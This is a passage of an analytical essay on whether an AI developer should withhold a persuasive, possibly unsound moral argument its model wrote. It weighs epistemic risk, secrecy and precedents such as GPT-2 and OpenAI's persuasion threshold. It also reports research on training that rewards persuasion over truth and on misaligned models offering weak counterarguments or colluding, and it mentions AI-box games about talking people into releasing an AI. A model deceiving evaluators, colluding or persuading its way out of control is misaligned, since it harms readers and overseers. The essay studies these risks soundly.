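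### Does an announcement invite people to look?

Someone who favors silence can reply that announcing a dangerous argument encourages people to look for it. This objection is often stronger for arguments than for recipes. Someone who hears about a new poison may still need materials and a laboratory to make it, but someone who hears that a model wrote a persuasive case against a particular restraint can ask another model for one, and knowing that such a case exists gives them a reason to keep trying after the first few attempts fail.

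Pozen accepts that some plans work only as deep secrets. In one of his hypothetical cases, health officials discover a new virus and, fearing a panic, say nothing until they know how dangerous it is. He objects that they would be deciding alone how to weigh the risk of panic against people's chance to take precautions, and that their expertise in viruses doesn't make them experts on that question. A developer with expertise in language models is in much the same position when it weighs a moral argument's value against its danger.

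An announcement can leave out the subject, however. A yearly statement that the developer withheld three moral or political arguments would give very little help to someone searching for them, and outsiders could still ask who reviewed them and under what rule. The developer would have to publish the statement even in years when it withheld nothing, or the first one would be a clue. It could also delay an entry for a few months if people might connect it with a recent event. A statement like this would be less informative than one that named the subject, but much better than leaving people unaware that the developer withholds arguments.

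The risk that people will go looking for a withheld text doesn't justify denying that it exists, because a developer can keep it secret without lying by consistently refusing to comment on such questions. Denial works better only if the developer has always answered them, since a sudden "no comment" would then reveal that it was withholding something. A developer with that history should start refusing to comment before it has anything to hide.

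## Can a developer tell a sound argument from one that only convinces?

If somebody finds a mistake in the 3,000-word argument, the developer's decision is much easier, because it can publish the text with the refutation or withhold it knowing that readers lose little. If the argument is sound, there is no refutation to publish, and people may need to know what it shows, because the restraint they are exercising may be hurting someone for no good reason.

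The developer knows little beyond how people reacted. Sixty of 200 employees said the text convinced them, and ten specialists found no flaw. These reactions are evidence of soundness only if sound arguments produce them more often than unsound ones do.

### Deller's case against trusting arguments

Ari Deller's *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) starts from the claims that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and that it plausibly won't be reliably truthful. According to McKenna's *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026), Deller expects this gap between persuasiveness and truthfulness even if AI companies mean well. People can tell when something has persuaded them, so developers can train a model to persuade. But people will increasingly lack the knowledge or ability to tell whether what the model wrote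 is true, so developers can't train for truth in the same way.

Such a system could write a persuasive argument for any conclusion. Many of these arguments would be what Deller calls infelicitous, meaning that the conclusion is false or the argument gives no good reason to believe it. At present, persuasiveness is a rough sign of quality, partly because persuasive arguments are hard for people to write. If AI produces enough persuasive but infelicitous arguments, persuasiveness will no longer be a sign of quality.

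Philosophers call a discovery like this an undercutting defeater. It is a reason to distrust how someone formed a belief, but not a reason to think the belief is false. John Pollock writes in *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* (2000) that undercutting defeaters "attack the connection between the premise and the conclusion". For example, if someone sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, they should stop relying on how the wall looks, though it may still be red.

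Deller compares arguments to diamonds. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat, until the 1990s, when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, which passes the same test. After that, passing the test no longer gave a jeweller any reason to think a stone was a diamond, even when it was one. Deller concludes that beliefs formed through argument will face a similar defeater, and that even the true ones won't amount to knowledge. This goes beyond the old sceptical point that we might always be mistaken, because it depends on bad arguments making up a large share of the persuasive ones.

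McKenna agrees that AI could do this damage but thinks the quantity of arguments matters more than their power. Models can write arguments on all sides of a question at almost no cost. The conclusions can't all be true, and nobody could properly examine more than a few of the arguments. Human intellectuals also defend incompatible conclusions persuasively, and McKenna thinks the only reason Deller can give for not dismissing their arguments too is that people produce them slowly.

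An invented calculation shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose 20% of the moral arguments a developer sends to its specialists are sound. The specialists find no flaw in 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. If an argument passes, the chance that it is sound is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The table keeps the 90% fixed and changes the other two figures.

| Situation | Share sound at the start | Unsound arguments that pass | Chance that an argument that passes is sound |
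|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| More persuasive arguments (Deller) | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| Many more bad arguments (McKenna) | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Unsound arguments pass as often as sound ones | 20% | 90% | 20% |

In the last row the specialists' verdict is worthless, since the chance is the same as before they read anything. In the other rows the verdict is less reliable to varying degrees, so a developer needs to know roughly how often its specialists miss a mistake.

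A developer also needs to know how an argument reached the specialists who reviewed it. If a model writes 10,000 unsound moral arguments and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past ten specialists, about ten arguments will get past them. Employees share the texts that impress them, so the developer may see only those ten arguments.

### Will AI become that persuasive?

The experiments only partly support Deller's first claim. AI models out-persuaded even coached debating champions, but lost this advantage when they had to write at the debaters' length and speed. Scale alone seems unlikely to make models much more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in pre-training computation adds 1.6 points, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated, raising a 12-point effect to 24 would take about 30 million times as much computation. Better post-training might achieve it sooner, and "within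 our lifetimes" allows plenty of time.

People may also resist persuasion. Some psychologists think humans have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a wariness of being misled. Deller replies that this wariness will either fail to stop AI from persuading people or become so extreme that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. McKenna adds that the sheer number of arguments could overwhelm people's vigilance, even if no single argument is unusually powerful.

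A developer doesn't have to know how persuadable the public is to judge whether it can trust its specialists. An argument could fail to persuade most voters and still contain a mistake that philosophers miss. The persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion among ordinary participants, so they provide no figure for the third column of the table.

### Training a model to convince philosophers

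Deller's second claim, about truthfulness, has better support. Suppose a developer tries to improve its model at moral philosophy by asking it for thousands of arguments, paying philosophers to rate them, and training the model to produce more of what they rate highly. The model learns to avoid the kinds of mistakes the philosophers notice, because those arguments get low ratings. But an argument with a mistake they miss may be rated as highly as a sound one, so training leaves those mistakes in place. A model trained this way could be especially good at fooling the people a developer would later ask to check its work.

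Something similar has happened on tasks with known answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training a model on human ratings raised people's assessment of its performance by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that this kind of training led evaluators to give more than 80% of responses the top rating. But on a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

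*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for how far they shifted beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. A better-designed reward, explicit guidance about strategy and a stronger starting model made the models both better behaved and more persuasive, so developers don't have to choose between honesty and persuasion. But a false moral premise is harder to catch than a fabricated statistic, because people can't look up whether it is false.

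A developer might instead penalise the model whenever it convinces philosophers of something provably wrong. This would help only on questions with provable answers, and the model might learn to behave well only on those.

Tom Stafford takes a more favourable view of persuasion in *Language models are persuasive*. Stafford points out that the most effective strategy in the large experiments was to offer facts and evidence, so being convinced is still connected to having reasons. This is a fair reply about economic policy, but it is weaker for disagreements about moral restraints, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what anyone may do.

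The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, offers two ways round the training problem. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could train a model slightly better than themselves, which would grade the next model, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. The second plan, from Carl Shulman, is to build several AI systems that reason differently (for example, by giving more or less weight to intuitions), test them on questions with checkable answers, and trust the best ones on philosophy.

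Bentham's Bulldog admits that both plans have weaknesses. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, and a method that works in physics might start from the wrong intuitions in ethics. He puts the chance that an AI able to answer the major moral questions correctly is even possible at about 60%. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, so developers have reason to keep trying. But neither plan helps a developer that has to decide this month whether to withhold a text.

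### What a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can largely ignore how convincing a proof sounds, because a program can check it. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules, whether the author is a professor or a model trained to please people.

Ethics has no equivalent, because people don't agree on which assumptions to start from. Moral philosophers can still prove that some assumptions conflict. In 2000, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of possible populations from better to worse can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each is hard to deny. The proof shows that we have to give up at least one condition, but it doesn't show which one.

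Pensatura, the prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building, uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized and a separate system to estimate probabilities. Clay is also asking philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success, which is less clear than it is for a chess program.

Formal checking can be very thorough without settling whether an argument is sound. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) is a study of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, with every theorem checked in two proof assistants, Lean and Isabelle. One of Gödel's assumptions is that necessary existence is a "positive" property. A computer can show what follows from this assumption, but not whether it is true. But checking can find mistakes that people have missed. In 2016, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported that an automated prover had found a contradiction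 in the assumptions of Gödel's original version, decades after he wrote it. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott avoids the problem.

Before a computer can check an essay, someone has to translate it into logic, and the translation may be wrong. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether models exploit this step by writing a translation that is easy to prove but doesn't match the original. It found no systematic exploitation across 303 logic problems when one model both translated and proved. When the two jobs were separated, unfaithful translations still occurred, but in different places, and current detection methods miss some kinds. An essay about morality is probably harder to translate than a logic problem, because words like "harm" and "consent" can change meaning from one page to the next.

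The translation may also settle the moral question by accident. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model picks out the ethical dilemmas in a text, writes down the relevant "moral facts", and writes the competing duties as statements for Z3, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together. Z3 can show that two duties conflict, but only after the model has decided what the duties are.

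Finally, an argument can contain a false premise even though none of its premises looks false. Suppose the 3,000 words rest on ten premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A specialist could examine an argument's ten premises one at a time and reasonably accept each, and there would still be a 40% chance that at least one was false. A reader who was almost certain beforehand that the restraint was justified could therefore reasonably conclude that at least one premise is false without knowing which.

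### Who can judge the text?

Employees can't assess an argument without reading it, and reading it may convince them. If a convinced employee reports that the argument is sound, the developer learns little, because a persuasive but unsound argument would lead to the same report.

The developer can't ignore the 60 convinced employees and listen only to the other 140. Some of the 140 may have noticed a weakness in the argument, but others may have skimmed the text or been too attached to the restraint to consider the case against it. A developer that appoints only unconvinced judges will tend to withhold arguments that conflict with its staff's existing opinions.

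Judges who find the text convincing may also underestimate its danger. The text is an argument against a limit on what people may do to one another, so a judge who accepts it may no longer regard some of the likely consequences as harm.

One remedy is to give each specialist a single premise without revealing the conclusion. Their feelings about the restraint then can't influence them, but they will miss any mistake in how the premises fit together. If "harm" means physical injury in the second premise and any setback at all in the seventh, each specialist may approve a premise that is reasonable on its own.

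The developer could also test the specialists by mixing in arguments that contain known mistakes and counting how many they catch. This would give an estimate for the third column of the table. The estimate would probably be too optimistic, because the test can only include mistakes that somebody has already found, and the most important ones are still undiscovered.

An AI judge can be persuaded too. Earlier work showed that models can be talked into false beliefs, and *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examined how six models respond to persuasion on general facts, medical questions and social bias. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake, so agreement among a thousand of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people.

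Asking the model that wrote the text for objections is riskier still if its goal is to get readers to accept the conclusion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a politician asks a trusted AI for the evidence against its claim and gets the weakest counterarguments available. A model from another company might give stronger objections, but the post warns that different AIs could collude, or that people might not know what to do when the AIs disagree.

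Readers who can't fully assess an argument often rely on what they know about its author. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who calls this "evidence about evidence". If a human expert wrote a text, or a demanding journal accepted it, that is some reason to take it seriously. In a comment on the post, Dale Miller replied that once a leading journal has accepted a paper, it matters much less whether a person wrote it.

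The 3,000 words have neither an expert author nor a journal's approval. Another commenter described trying to follow Claude's difficult passages with no confidence that they made sense. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that the effort would be worthwhile. Specialists reading a model's text may have the same trouble. If they give up on a hard passage, they may still report that they found no flaw.

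### Ignoring arguments one can't refute

Readers can defend themselves against a convincing but false argument without finding its mistake. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's account seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other eccentric historians finally helped, because they were just as convincing but their theories contradicted one another. Alexander decided to stop evaluating such arguments and accept what professional archaeologists believe.

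This means admitting that one can't refute an argument and still declining to believe it or act on it. Alexander justifies the policy with the same reasoning as the last row of the table. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. Someone who hears a good argument for terrorism can reply "You can prove anything with arguments" without acting on it.

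Many people already seem to behave this way, which makes publication less dangerous than the number of readers it stumps would suggest. A reader may be unable to answer the 3,000-word argument and still not act on it. The developer's 60 convinced employees can do the same, and should, because their conviction proves little. But the policy protects only those who adopt it, and the rare reader who would act on a dangerous text probably hasn't.

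Alexander acknowledges that the policy also has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that something everybody accepts is wrong. A slave owner who dismissed every argument he couldn't answer would have gone on owning slaves. Alexander therefore applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields where he knows little, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

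It is also harder to apply to morality than to ancient history. Alexander could defer to archaeologists who had spent their careers on the evidence. A reader of the 3,000 words can defer to custom or to moral philosophers, but custom has often been wrong and moral philosophers disagree. If Deller is right, experts would lose the most. When an argument in their own field convinces them, they can now treat that as decent evidence that it is sound, but they would have to become as guarded as everyone else.

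### Where the mistake could be

If the argument in the invented case is sound, a correct formal translation would pass every check, and the specialists would still find no flaw. The 60 convinced employees would have a true belief, but on Deller's view they might not know it if the model's unsound arguments would have convinced them just as easily. Readers who ignore arguments they can't refute would continue to follow a restraint that is mistaken.

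If the argument is unsound because a step doesn't follow, a faithful formal version would fail the check, and the developer could publish the text with the gap marked. If it is unsound because a premise is false, the formal version would pass, just as a sound argument would. Publication would then be the best chance of finding the mistake, because a critic might know something about that premise that none of the ten specialists knows.

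When nobody can tell whether an argument is sound, a formal check is still worth running because it might reveal a gap in the reasoning. If it finds none, the argument is somewhat more likely to be sound, but the developer still doesn't know whether the premises are true. The developer can sometimes prove that a moral argument is unsound but can hardly ever prove that one is sound, so it would publish almost no moral arguments if it published only those it had proved sound. Withholding only those it had proved unsound would mean withholding the ones it already knew how to answer.

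## How much harm does withholding prevent?

Withholding a dangerous argument may prevent no harm if somebody else publishes a similar one a month later. The developer in the invented case can't tell whether the 3,000-word argument is sound, but it can still ask how much harm keeping it private would prevent, and whether that would outweigh the downsides.

### A simple model

Let H be the harm the argument would do if it became public, and B the good it would do, for example by correcting a mistaken belief. Let q be the chance that an equivalent argument becomes public anyway. Let C be the burden of secrecy itself, which includes the work of guarding the text, the loss of people's trust if it leaks, and any wrong the developer does to people by withholding the argument from them.

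If the developer publishes, the net harm is H − B. If it withholds, the same net harm still happens with probability q, and the developer pays C in any case, so the expected loss is q(H − B) + C. Withholding is therefore better when:

(1 − q)(H − B) > C

Suppose H is 100, B is 40 and C is 20. If there is an even chance that the argument will appear anyway, the left side is:

(1 − 0.5) × (100 − 40) = 30

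This is more than 20, so withholding pays. If the chance is 80%, it doesn't:

(1 − 0.8) × (100 − 40) = 12

With these values, the developer should withhold the text if q is below two-thirds and publish it if q is higher. If B is greater than H, withholding is never the better choice.

The values are invented, and real ones would be very hard to find. H depends on how many readers would turn violent, which the developer has almost no way to measure. If H could be anything from 50 to 150, the left side at q = 0.5 could range from 5 to 55, so the developer wouldn't know what to do even if it knew the other three values exactly. B depends on whether the argument is sound. Much of C is distrust that arises only if the secret comes out.

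A developer that has already decided what to do can choose numbers that justify its decision. The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements. Two employees who argue about whether the text is dangerous may find that they agree about H but disagree about q, which they can at least investigate.

### The value of delay

The model's biggest omission is time. Suppose somebody is certain to publish an equivalent argument in six months, so q is 1 and withholding looks like a pure loss. If the net harm of 60 would build up evenly over five years, a six-month delay avoids 6 of it, which is still less than the 20 lost by withholding.

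Delay alone prevents little harm, but it can prevent much more if the developer assigns specialists to refute the text. If they found a flaw during those six months, and publishing their refutation reduced H from 100 to 50, the delay would prevent 50. Even ignoring the 6, this would justify a loss of 20 if the chance of success were above 40%. But publishing the text would let many more critics examine it, and they might find the flaw sooner.

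The model also depends on anyone else's version of the argument doing the same harm. But a philosopher might publish it with careful objections, and a propagandist might add a list of targets.

### How soon would somebody else have it?

Rival developers train their models on much of the same text, so a rival's model of similar ability may well write a similar argument. Open-weight models matter even more, because their developers can't stop people from using downloaded copies. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks how far these models trail the best closed ones, put the gap at six to seven months for hacking ability. In May, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten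 months on tests with private ones.

None of these figures measures skill at moral argument. The gap in persuasion may be smaller, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to persuade about as well as GPT-4o. But the text in the invented case came from an unreleased model, which may be ahead of the closed models in these comparisons.

A capable model also isn't enough, because someone has to ask it the right question, recognise the answer as important and publish it. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask strong models for the best case against the restraint, and each has one chance in 1,000 of getting an equivalent argument and publishing it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

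1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 2,000 people it is 86%. Withholding stops being worthwhile at two-thirds. The first figure is just below that and the second is well above it, so a moderate rise in public interest could reverse the decision. People may also think of the argument without any help from AI. If none of the ten specialists had come across it before, that would be some evidence that it is hard to think of.

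Even if an equivalent argument appears, it may not reach the same readers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. It points out that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. When the knowledge is a moral argument, this zone includes almost anybody who can follow 3,000 words, whereas a difficult recipe is useful only to people with the necessary skill. A graduate student with an open-weight model might find the argument unaided. The developer is worried about a different reader, such as an angry man who might not find it because he would never have thought of asking for it.

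### "Somebody else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not count the likelihood that others will publish the same work. Otherwise, every researcher with a dangerous result can justify publishing it on the grounds that others will, and they all publish.

Suppose two developers have the same argument, and each puts q at 0.8, mainly because it expects the other to publish. With the values above, both publish. If they both withheld it, and the chance of its appearing from anywhere else was only 30%, together they would prevent an expected net harm of:

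(1 − 0.3) × (100 − 40) = 42

Each would lose 20 through secrecy, or 40 in total, so withholding would be just worthwhile. If five developers each lost the full 20, the total loss would be 100, and it would be better for them all to publish. So asking what the whole field should do doesn't always favour restraint. Reasoning this way also helps only if the other developers go along. A developer that withholds a text after its rival has published the same argument still bears the loss from secrecy but prevents almost no harm.

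### The unilateralist's curse

Holders who all want what is best for the public may still publish something they shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone and each estimates its value with some error. If the action is harmful on balance, it takes only one member who thinks otherwise for it to happen. Suppose publishing an argument would be a mistake, and each of five developers holding it independently has a 10% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one does is:

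1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The chance that someone releases the information grows with the number of people who hold it, even if all of them are careful. In the paper's model, if a typical error in estimating the harm is as large as the harm, the chance is about 50% with only four people. In one of its examples, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and all had kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny.

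The 41% figure holds only if the five developers decide independently, and they may not, because they hire similar people who read the same papers. If they always reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 10%, but they would also share any mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could first share their evidence and reasoning with each other, although they may not know who else is in the same position, and they may still disagree afterwards. When the decision is about a dangerous argument, sharing the evidence may also mean spreading the argument itself.

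A holder can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer can assume that it has probably overestimated the benefits of publishing if no other holder is in favour, and publish only if the case still looks good after allowing for that. In one version of the model, the benefit a holder should require before acting nearly doubles when the group grows from two to four. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, and real benefits seldom come as a single number. But holders who allow for the curse suffer less from it, and the post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a problem for agents in general.

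Holders can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote or imagining how a vote would go. For either kind of vote, someone has to choose the voters. If only those able to publish can vote, a company that decided against building such models has no say, which makes a result in favour of publication more likely. The organisers could let everyone affected vote, but they would have to tell them about the argument first.

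The paper also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that the curse may even have done good overall, if other pressures made people too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

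Ellsberg's case is a serious problem for a vote among AI developers. All five might prefer to withhold an argument that embarrassed the industry, so their agreement would be weak evidence that it was dangerous. The curse can also work against openness. If publishing a text required all five to agree, the most nervous company could block it for everyone.

### Attackers and defenders

In computer security, publishing a weakness often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the weakness completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers who criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2 relied heavily on a comparison with computer security.

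Shevlane and Dafoe think it fits much AI research badly, because the weakness often lies in how people deal with one another. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. No update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and people wouldn't want one, because voices are usually a good way to recognise someone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their framework compares only misuse and protection against it, so it leaves out most of what B includes.

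As with software, publishing an argument helps defenders as well as attackers, because critics can't refute an argument they haven't read. By contrast, publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium mainly helps attackers, because the design doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

A refutation is harder to deliver than a software patch, which someone else can install for the user. Readers who accept a dangerous argument have to come across the refutation, read it and be willing to change their minds again. If the argument is sound, defenders can only warn people about where it doesn't apply.

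### How well do rebuttals work?

In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of a misleading one. When Costello and colleagues repeated the test with the standard version of GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15 points, to 3 points below its level before the misleading conversation. One participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49% to 99% after the model argued for it, then fell to 10% after the correction.

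A rebuttal can also come quickly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run in the days after the 2024 attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Americans who held conspiratorial views about these events held them less strongly after discussing them with an AI than people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else.

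The content of the rebuttal seems to matter most. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues roughly halved the length of the AI's replies in one condition and presented the conversation as a debate in another. Neither change made the AI detectably less persuasive. The researchers suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

This is encouraging if an argument's flaw is a factual mistake, but less so if it is a false moral premise. Rebutting one argument also may not prepare people for the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. A model could write a new argument for the same conclusion every day.

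### Warning people in advance

Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean exposing people to a weakened form of a misleading technique so that they resist it later. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players act as producers of misinformation.

The evidence for inoculation is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made them better at telling reliable information from unreliable, without making them distrust everything. Another review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation slightly improved people's judgments of credibility but did not reliably reduce their willingness to share misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing the game made people more likely to call any message false and improved their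 ability to tell true messages from false ones little, if at all. Being more suspicious of every argument protects people somewhat from bad arguments, but it also makes them benefit less from good ones.

One simple warning has done better against chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a warning and 13.1 with a prominent label saying its content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to such notices and stop paying attention.

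A warning can work without revealing what the argument is about. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a general notice that models can be told to persuade and may present evidence selectively worked about as well as one that also disclosed which side the model would take. The general notice didn't significantly reduce trust in AI. But a warning made no detectable difference in the *Just the Facts* experiments. Warnings may therefore reduce the effect of factual evidence less than that of policy arguments, since policy questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. Moral arguments are probably more like policy arguments.

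Suppose a warning halves both the harm and the benefit of the 3,000 words, so that H is 50 and B is 20. Publishing them with the warning then does a net harm of 30. If q is 0.5 and anyone else would publish the argument without a warning, withholding has an expected loss of:

0.5 × (100 − 40) + 20 = 50

Publishing with a warning is better here than withholding, which is better than publishing without a warning. Withholding would be the best of the three only if q were below about 17%.

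Nobody knows whether a warning would affect the rare reader who turns violent. If it made thoughtful readers dismiss the argument but had no effect on dangerous ones, the benefit (B) would fall from 40 to 20 while the harm (H) stayed at 100. The net harm would be 80, compared with 60 for publishing the text without a warning.

### Roko's basilisk

Trying to suppress an argument can also make it famous. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted the basilisk argument on Less Wrong, a blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument was that a future AI might punish people who knew of it and didn't help to create it, in which case reading the argument would put someone at risk. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, other users generally rejected the argument because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. Yudkowsky nevertheless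 deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for several years.

The ban drew attention to the argument. Other websites discussed it, and RationalWiki eventually gave it its own article. Less Wrong's users couldn't discuss on their own site what Roko had argued or why they disagreed. As a result, RationalWiki remained the main source for years, and many outsiders concluded that Less Wrong's users believed the argument. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* ran an article about it. One Less Wrong user said in *Today's xkcd*, a discussion of the comic, that Yudkowsky should have treated Roko's post as a teaching moment.

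Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but he feared that some unknown variant might be. Since nobody would benefit from reading any of them, he saw no reason to leave the post up. In the model's terms, he set B to zero, so even a small H justified deletion. But he overlooked C, and the ban itself raised q to almost 1.

Secrecy can also give an argument a reputation for persuasiveness that outsiders can't check. For example, Yudkowsky has kept private his "AI-box" conversations, in which he played an AI trying to talk someone into releasing it.

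The basilisk is weak evidence about suppression in general. Alignment Forum calls it an isolated and unusual incident, and hardly anyone hears about suppressions that succeed. Yudkowsky also removed a post that people had already read, whereas nobody outside the company would notice that it had withheld a text it never published. The basilisk is more like a chatbot that answers a moral question for months and then starts refusing. Users would notice the change and post the old answers online.

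## What have developers done with models that may be persuasive?

AI companies have had to decide what to release without knowing how much harm waiting would prevent. Their published decisions concern whole models, and no company seems to have announced withholding a particular argument. OpenAI, which has the longest record, held back GPT-2 in 2019, partly because the model's text was convincing. From 2023 to 2025, it had a rule against releasing any model that was too persuasive.

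### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of eight million web pages that could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. The company published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

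Most of these fears are about deception. A fake news story works if readers mistake it for a real one, even if it contains no argument. GPT-2 also tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, so it could hardly have written the 3,000 words in the invented case. Its text was convincing in that readers might think a journalist had written it. The issue was not whether it could change anyone's mind about a moral question.

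OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, leaving time between them to watch for harm. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In an early test by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. In a later test, these three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies, but by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

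The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether delaying GPT-2's release was worthwhile. GPT-2 may have been of little use to propagandists, they may have used it without anyone noticing, or the delay may have helped. The delay gave OpenAI time to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. But in August, six months after the announcement, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full version.

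The credibility scores also show a weakness of staged release. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, so publishing it looked like a small change. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could release a very persuasive model through a series of small steps.

### A threshold for persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release them. Aleksander Madry, who then led the company's preparedness work, said "We really need to have science" in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI would give each model one of four ratings for each of four risks: hacking, weapons such as pathogens and nuclear bombs, the model's ability to act by itself, and persuasion.

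| Rating | What the model's content can do | Consequence if safeguards don't lower the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adds no risk to society, like a balanced essay on politics | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as an average news article or political advertisement | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Persuades as well as someone who changes opinion across a whole country | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
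| Critical | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own natural interest | OpenAI must stop developing it |

This is the clearest rule any developer has published for withholding a model because it is persuasive. It would have applied even if the model's arguments were honest, because the ratings were based on how persuasive the model was, whatever methods it used.

The gap between Medium (as persuasive as an average news article) and High (as persuasive as a national leader) is very wide. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI models persuaded people better than champion debaters did, which puts the models well above Medium's benchmark. But that result doesn't show whether the models were as persuasive as a national leader, who also has fame, allies and years of repetition. Two honest testers could look at the same 13-point effect and disagree about whether the rule allowed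 release.

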